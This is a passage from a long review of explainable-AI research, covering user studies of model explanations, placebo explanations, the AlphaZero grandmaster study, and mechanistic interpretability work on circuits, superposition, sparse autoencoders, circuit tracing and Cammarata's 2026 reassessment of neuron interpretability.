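Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the transparent two-input model as for the eight-input black box. However, people who saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and seeing the weights did them almost no harm. Both results suggest that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

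Rudin's argument for interpretable models relies partly on people noticing mistakes in a model they can read, as the power company's engineers did. The engineers knew the electrical grid well, but these participants were online workers who had practised on ten apartments or fewer. The experiments therefore do not refute her argument, but they show that being able to read a model is not enough to catch its mistakes.

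### Finding a model's errors

Data scientists should be better prepared than online workers to find errors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 of them examine a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, which is interpretable and adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five used SHAP plots of a more complex model. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions jump at 38.

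On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed something wrong with the ages. Another saw the jump and accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Everyone had an explanation tool, so the study cannot show whether they would have found more problems without one.

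Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled plots that showed the least important inputs as the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it was ready. People with the additive model read their plots more accurately than people with SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the plots were scrambled. For trained users, this gives some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models.

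Adebayo and his colleagues, who had tested saliency maps on networks with random weights, also tested whether people could use such maps to reject a faulty classifier. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, the classifier's answers and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the classifier. The median ratings were:

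| Classifier | With gradient maps | With SmoothGrad | With Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrongly labelled pictures | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the second classifier did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. With Integrated Gradients, the second classifier got the same median rating as the one without a known fault. Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. Checking the answers does not reveal the fault when a misleading background leads a classifier to the right answer, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

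A larger experiment tested whether explanations could reveal a fault that people did not already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and warned only some of them that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue. Participants saw one of the following:

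- SmoothGrad maps
- the training pictures that had most influenced the answer
- results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes
- the classifier's predictions alone, as a control.

Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that the classifier relied on a misleading cue. With the warning, only TCAV helped, and only when the cue was easy to see.

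Explanations may therefore be better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. If a network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a saliency map for an X-ray without the tag cannot highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps could highlight a cue in the picture even when the classifier did not rely on it, so a user who already suspected the classifier of relying on that cue might wrongly think the map confirmed it. The husky experiment with LIME went better, but its cue was large and familiar, and many of the students had thought of it before they saw any explanations.

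### Whether people decide better with explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues observed that earlier experiments had often found people more accurate with explanations, but that in nearly all of them the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and people with the AI's help scored 75%. Explanations could have helped there just by persuading people to follow the more accurate AI.

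To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by always agreeing with the AI. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either words highlighted by LIME or an argument prepared by one of the researchers.

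On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. On none of the tasks did explanations significantly improve on showing the confidence alone. An explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. A made-up example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80:

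| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 |

Accuracy is the same, but the person now catches only 6 of the AI's 20 mistakes. That could matter a lot in medicine or lending, because people there often keep the final decision to catch such mistakes.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw LIME's highlights were 5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to distrust the AI. Improving the explanations did not solve the problem on the other tasks. In one version, a researcher picked the most convincing phrase for the AI's answer and, when the AI was unsure, another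 for the opposite answer. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these phrases found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the phrases did not make people significantly more accurate.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.64 is a difference of 6.4 points. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all on generative AI. The two analyses found:

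| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments in which the AI gave explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average they were less accurate together than the better of the two was alone. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should pay less attention to explanations, since experiments with and without them had similar results. That suggestion goes further than their evidence, because the experiments differed widely in their tasks and participants, and an average over many kinds of explanation could hide one that helps. Bansal and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence about the explanations they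 tested, because their participants did the same task with and without explanations.

Whether people or the AI did better alone was a better predictor of success. When people did better, the two together outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The 2024 paper describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On bird pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations might help most where they enable people to make that judgement, but the experiments on finding errors show how difficult that is.

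In the 2026 analysis, gains were larger in experiments with explanations (p = 0.002). This is encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. They compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. They also report the association only for gains over people working alone. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to accept its advice will increase those gains, even if it makes them worse at catching mistakes.

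### Placebo explanations

An explanation might persuade people because of the information in it, or just because they were given one. To separate these effects, researchers use placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. In a small 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, placebo explanations in a nutrition advice app increased trust about as much as real ones (as described by Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025, in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*).

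Shymanski and colleagues ran their own experiment with online workers who solved chess puzzles. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. During practice, a program recommended the best move whenever someone made a mistake. Some people received no explanation, some a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and some an informative explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was

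1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

so solving a puzzle in 2 moves and 32 seconds scored 0.125. The average scores were:

| Explanation during practice | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People given informative explanations did significantly better on the test than people given placebo explanations. They also did better than people given no explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only 70 people remained after the researchers excluded unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts. Despite the difference in test results, all three groups rated their satisfaction about equally, and the two groups given explanations rated them as equally good at explaining.

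The researchers had expected even a placebo explanation to satisfy people more than no explanation, but it did not. They suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Other placebo experiments have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one in which placebos made people agree with a classifier much more often, and another in which placebos increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

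Satisfaction and trust are therefore poor evidence that an explanation has informed anyone. If a study finds that people trust a system more with an explanation than without one, an explanation with no useful information might have raised trust just as much. DARPA's finding that users preferred systems that explained their decisions is open to this objection. A stronger study would include a placebo group and measure something people can do only if they have learned from the explanation, as the chess test did.

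The same problem may affect explanations in which a language model rewrites SHAP values as prose. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested such texts on five tasks involving forecasts of a household's electricity use, with language models as the readers. The texts did not improve accuracy on any task, and a placebo test suggested that they made the readers more confident regardless of their content. People might respond differently to the same texts.

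### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In another chess experiment, the participants were among the best players in the world. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for ideas that human players might not know. They represented each idea as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. They then searched for the list with the smallest total size,

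minimise Σ |vᵢ|

under conditions that tied it to AlphaZero's choice of moves. Minimising the total pushes most of the numbers to zero, which keeps the idea simple.

The researchers kept ideas that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI program could learn and use. They collected chess positions to illustrate each idea. In one position, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

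Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then took another test. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the second test. This is unusually direct evidence that people can learn from the internal workings of an AI system that is better than they are, because the tests measured the players' performance instead of whether they liked the explanations.

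But the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen some other way. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from studying a strong program's moves, as grandmasters do anyway. The researchers also did not describe the ideas in words, so the players had to work out each one from examples. Less talented players might have learned little this way.

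The grandmasters, like the online workers learning forks and pins, were studying to play better later without help. But a loan officer reading an explanation has to decide at once whether to accept a particular piece of advice. The chess results therefore suggest that explanations can teach people, but they are weak evidence that explanations help people judge advice.

### Testing explanations on their intended users

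Many of the larger experiments used online workers, who are cheap and easy to recruit but may not resemble a system's eventual users. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Results from online workers may therefore underestimate how much AI helps professionals, although the comparison covered AI help in general, not explanations specifically.

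Healthcare has more specific evidence. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* began with 8,226 different papers from a search in May 2024. Its first screening was meant to keep only those that tested explanations on people, and a later one picked out healthcare applications. That left 274 papers, which the reviewers read more closely:

| What the reviewers found | Papers |
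|---|---|
| No user study | 84 |
| No evaluation of the explanation itself | 39 |
| Participants without relevant knowledge | 18 |
| A person or script standing in for the AI | 19 |
| Excluded for other reasons, such as missing details | 32 |
| Suitable for the review | 82 |

The participants in the 18 papers with unsuitable participants might have been, for example, people without medical training who judged explanations of breast cancer predictions. The reviewers had tried to remove papers without a user study, but 84 remained, about 31% of the total. The share is probably higher among all healthcare papers on explainable AI.

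## 2020–2026: from explaining predictions to studying a network's internal workings

The explanations in most of these user studies linked a model's inputs to its output and left out everything in between. A saliency map can suggest that a classifier relied on a dog's face, but it can't show how the network recognized the face from pixels. Around 2020, some researchers moved from scoring inputs to studying neurons and the connections between them. In this approach, now called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out a network's computation from its weights and activations.

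In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared the shift towards studying a network's internal workings with the arrival of the microscope in biology. They wrote that most interpretability work looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour, and asked what people would find if they instead spent thousands of hours tracing single neurons, and even single weights.

### Neurons and circuits

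The main example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) was InceptionV1, the network with which Google won the ImageNet contest in 2014. The paper made three claims about neural networks, all presented as speculative. The first was that networks consist of internal features, patterns of activation that each stand for one concept, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a recognisable piece of the computation. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

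The best-supported internal features were curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that each respond to curved lines in a particular orientation. Images that researchers generated to activate one of these neurons contained curves, as did the ImageNet photographs that activated it most. Drawings of curves activated it only when the curves were close to the expected orientation. When the researchers rotated a picture, the neuron's activation faded and the detector for the next orientation became active.

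The weights supported the same interpretation. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a simpler curve detector to a more sophisticated one, and the strong positive weights lie along a curve. Neurons in later layers that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

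This is better evidence than most saliency maps have had, because the checks can go wrong in different ways, and the handmade version would probably have failed if the account had been badly mistaken. Olah and colleagues still acknowledged that there might be a rare second cause of activation, and they didn't understand the role of many small weights. They also described circuits for more complex things, such as a car detector that combines wheels and windows. But these were a few examples from one network, and other examples might have looked less tidy.

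### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

One neuron in InceptionV1, which *Feature Visualization* had already discussed in 2017, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for something cats and cars had in common and concluded there was nothing. The pictures they generated for this neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic and described them as a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts, which nobody can examine separately.

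To explain why these neurons form, they pointed to a circuit in which a car detector fed into neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. They thought the network was storing the car signal across the dog neurons to save space, and that later neurons could recover it as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together. They called this superposition. More generally, superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more internal features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

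### Three concepts in two neurons

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the network needs to keep track of three concepts: cat, car and ship. Each concept gets a direction in the plane formed by the two activations, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), ship = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds the directions of the concepts that are present. A later neuron recovers a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by that concept's corresponding number, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

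| Concepts present | Activations of the two neurons | Recovered values for cat, car, ship |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and ship | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

With only a cat present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ReLU step removes all the interference. With a cat and a car, the cat and car values each come out at half their true size. With all three, the directions cancel, and the layer looks the same as for an empty picture.

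This arrangement works better when the concepts are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, then about 1% of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. The network makes mistakes on those few pictures but can represent a third concept. If each appears in half of all pictures, 57% of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one, so the arrangement works badly.

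*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study from Anthropic, trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they used superposition, and used it more as the concepts became rarer. In some of these networks, the directions formed regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedrons. The researchers suspected that these shapes were partly specific to the toy model. The study shows that training can produce superposition, but it does not show how much of it a large network contains.

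In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents only two concepts, cat as (0.71, 0.71) and car as (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both concepts, so it is polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles and do not interfere, so there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions, which must overlap, and also require that a single procedure can recover each internal feature to a stated accuracy.

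### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition hides internal features from anyone who looks at one neuron at a time, a researcher needs some way to recover them. The standard tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few internal features from a large learned set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). It takes a list of activations x and computes

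f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ vᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of internal feature i, vᵢ is its direction, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and the weights Wₑ and the constants b and c are also learned. There are usually many more internal features than neurons. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the total strength, which encourages the SAE to use few internal features at a time. Each direction vᵢ has a length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the second term just by making strengths tiny and directions long.

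The second term is necessary because different combinations of directions can reconstruct the same activations perfectly. In the example with cats, cars and ships, the three directions add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) equal both 1 × cat and 2 × cat + 1 × car + 1 × ship. The second term is λ for the first combination and 4λ for the other, so training favours the first, which happens to be correct.

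The sparsity penalty can also favour a wrong answer. When a cat and a car are both present, the correct description uses two internal features and has a penalty of 2λ. If the SAE has a spare fourth direction, training can point it at (0.5, 0.87), where it stands for "cat with car" and reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of λ. The SAE then has a feature that the network lacks. The penalty makes strengths too small as well. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for a lone cat is 0.9 instead of 1.

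Bricken and colleagues applied their method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons and internal features, without knowing which were which, on how well each fitted one interpretation, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median internal feature scored 12. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method, with up to 34 million internal features, to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers raised the feature far above its normal level, the model described itself as the bridge, which is evidence that the feature affects what the model does.

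### Circuit tracing

An SAE lists the internal features active in one layer, but not how they produce an answer. In March 2025, two papers from Anthropic, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, introduced and applied a method for tracing how internal features influence one another. It works on one prompt at a time:

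1. Train a relative of the SAE, called a transcoder, to predict what each block of neurons will output from what comes into it. Like an SAE, it uses only a few internal features at a time.
2. Replace the neurons with the transcoder's internal features. For the chosen prompt, add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and copy the attention weights from the original model.
3. Calculate how much each active internal feature contributes to every later one. With the attention weights fixed, this is a simple product. A strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contribute 2.
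4. Keep the largest contributions and draw them as a graph.
5. Test the graph by suppressing or adding internal features in the original model.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder had 30 million internal features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had merely memorised "Austin" as the answer to this prompt would not have changed its answer that way, so the test supports the view that the model reasoned in two steps. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

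Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and their published examples come from that quarter. The method copies the attention weights from the original model, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which may be the most important step for some prompts.

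### Testing internal features on untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the usual analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that AI research has the same problem. They say that methods including feature attribution, SAEs and even some tests that intervene on a network can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

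Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on SAEs that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Another language model then wrote a description of each internal feature and used it to predict when the feature would be active. The predictions were about as good for the random models as for the trained ones.

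A network with random weights has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations in it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover a pattern in those activations that appears whenever the text contains "Tuesday". The description "the word Tuesday" will predict that pattern perfectly, even though it describes only the text. A high score for how well descriptions predict activations therefore cannot show that an SAE has found something the network learned, although some of the features it finds in a trained network may be real.

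Korznikov and colleagues (2026) varied the SAE instead of the network, training SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing what a model does. Shi and colleagues take the results as a warning that a high score need not mean the directions are right. On artificial data with known internal features, ordinary SAEs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations but found only 9% of the true features. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, but good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether they had found the right features.

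SAEs also reconstructed activations less well than it seemed. A common test is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's version and measure how much worse the language model gets at predicting the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer usually made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires replacements in several layers, which could make predictions even worse. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed with the point but replied that converting losses into computation is difficult. The error terms added in circuit tracing keep predictions from getting worse but leave part of the computation unexplained.

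### SAEs compared with simpler methods

Even an incomplete set of internal features could be useful, so researchers also tested SAEs on practical tasks. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda reported that classifiers using SAE features were worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, and the SAE classifiers were furthest behind it on kinds of request that were not in the training data. Training new SAEs on conversations closed about half of the gap. The team decided to give SAEs lower priority, though it had found them useful for noticing misleading patterns in datasets.

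AxBench, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), made a broader comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It used 500 concepts and two tasks. The first was to detect whether a concept was present in a text, and the second was to make the model write about the concept while still following the user's instructions. One simple baseline, difference in means, averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. Average scores were:

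| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering the model (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking or instructing a language model in words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |

When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature, detection improved to about 0.92. Many SAEs therefore contained a suitable feature, but its written description was a poor way to find it. Anyone who relies on such descriptions to interpret a circuit has the same problem.

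These comparisons do not test the main reason for having SAEs, which is that they might reveal concepts nobody had thought of. A probe needs someone to name the concept and label examples of it. SAEs may still be valuable for discovering new concepts, but each discovery needs a separate check, because SAEs also produce features like "cat with car".

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Suppose that a circuit passes every test, so that it reproduces the network's behaviour and changes to it have the predicted effects. A different circuit might pass the same tests. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search for every candidate explanation. One task was "exclusive or", in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it:

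- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

In a single trained network, the researchers found dozens of different subnetworks that each did the task perfectly on their own. Each subnetwork could be interpreted, on average, as carrying out hundreds of different combinations of logical steps. When the researchers started from the algorithms instead, they again found more than one that matched the network, even when they intervened on its neurons.

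Two explanations can both be correct if they answer different questions, as the two explanations of the loan applicant's refusal did. But the two accounts of "exclusive or" are both supposed to describe the steps this network carries out. If both pass every test, either the tests are too weak or there is no single answer to which steps the network carries out. Larger networks might allow fewer explanations, since they have to do many tasks with the same weights, or they might allow far more. No one can search them exhaustively to find out.

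Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation like a statistical estimate. Researchers would state alternative explanations in advance, test their own against them, and report their uncertainty. For the Dallas prompt, they would present their graph alongside the other graphs that fit almost as well.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation of superposition

SAEs and circuit tracing both began from the belief that neurons were too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that belief but rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the founding examples of superposition.

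Cammarata first returns to the circuit in which a car detector fed into dog neurons. The original interpretation required a later neuron to recover the car signal from that combination, but Cammarata says none does. He now thinks the connections were ordinary generalisation, in which the network reused a detector for something related. The original team showed no other circuit of this kind, he never saw another, and as far as he knows nobody has published one.

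*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues had explicitly ruled out a subtle shared feature, based on generated pictures. Looking at the same pictures again cannot settle which interpretation is right. Testing the neuron on drawings of plain V shapes would be better, just as drawings of curves helped show that the curve detectors respond to curves.

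Cammarata's strongest evidence is a new experiment on InceptionV1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind.

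The smallest networks seem to have had coarser neurons. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, these networks' neurons should have mixed unrelated concepts the most. This is a good argument against superposition as the main explanation for such mixing in InceptionV1, though it depends on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

He proposes that most neurons that still look polysemantic developed each new function from an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might miss this connection and think that its functions were unrelated.

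### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted numbers concern language models. In 2023, a project at OpenAI that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A neuron in such a model can be strongly positive for one kind of text and strongly negative for another, and each sign of its activation is called a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

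The two percentages measure different things. The 2023 project studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron and used it to predict the neuron's activation on each word. The 1.7% were the neurons whose predicted and actual activations had a correlation above 0.7, which means the description accounted for at least about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49). A neuron could have one clear job and still fail this test because GPT-4 described it badly. The newer audit measured how many jobs each pole has, so a neuron with unrelated positive and negative jobs would count as two clean poles.

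So the change from 1.7% to 90% could reflect a newer model, better tools, a different question or a more generous standard, and the figures do not show how much each contributed. An earlier study used yet another standard. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, which found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. A neuron with several patterns could still have a single function if those patterns are related.

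Cammarata acknowledges much of this in a note on the 90% figure. He explains that the figure depends on how deep in the network a neuron is, what counts as one thing, and especially how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds to the *Titanic*, but it also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the *Titanic*, 3 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines. Researchers would count one subject with a cut-off of 5, but three related subjects with a cut-off of 1.

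A cut-off can also be a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation, and these select different examples. In smaller sets that Cammarata studied more closely, counting strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a different standard, since a neuron with three related functions would meet it. Cammarata thinks a single score is not very important and calls it only a broad pointer. He included one because early readers felt lost without it.

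Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the model does not depend on them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each word, or piece of a word, to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. The rise is small on average, but rare abilities could suffer more.

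They also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles a passage about, say, the *Titanic*. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the third test, the agents were able to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have a small number of describable roles, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

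### Replies to Cammarata

According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article, some researchers saw the essay as a historic moment, but others were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the researchers behind AxBench, said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

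Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the companion paper, which contains controlled tests and appeared three weeks after the article. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how a model arrives at an answer.

The number of neurons involved shows how large the remaining part could be. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models with public weights and measured how many neurons each had to keep for every token so that its prediction error rose by no more than 2.9%. As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed still rose:

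| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had one clear job, a full account of how the model processes a single token would have to cover 286,000 neurons. No one could follow that, so someone would have to summarise it, and the summary could be unfaithful. The study also qualifies Goodfire's sparsity result. Goodfire kept about 8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left untouched an extra expert that is always active. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. These counts do not show whether individual neurons have one job.

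A different group, Shone and Dunlap (2026), found support for part of Cammarata's case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron is polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

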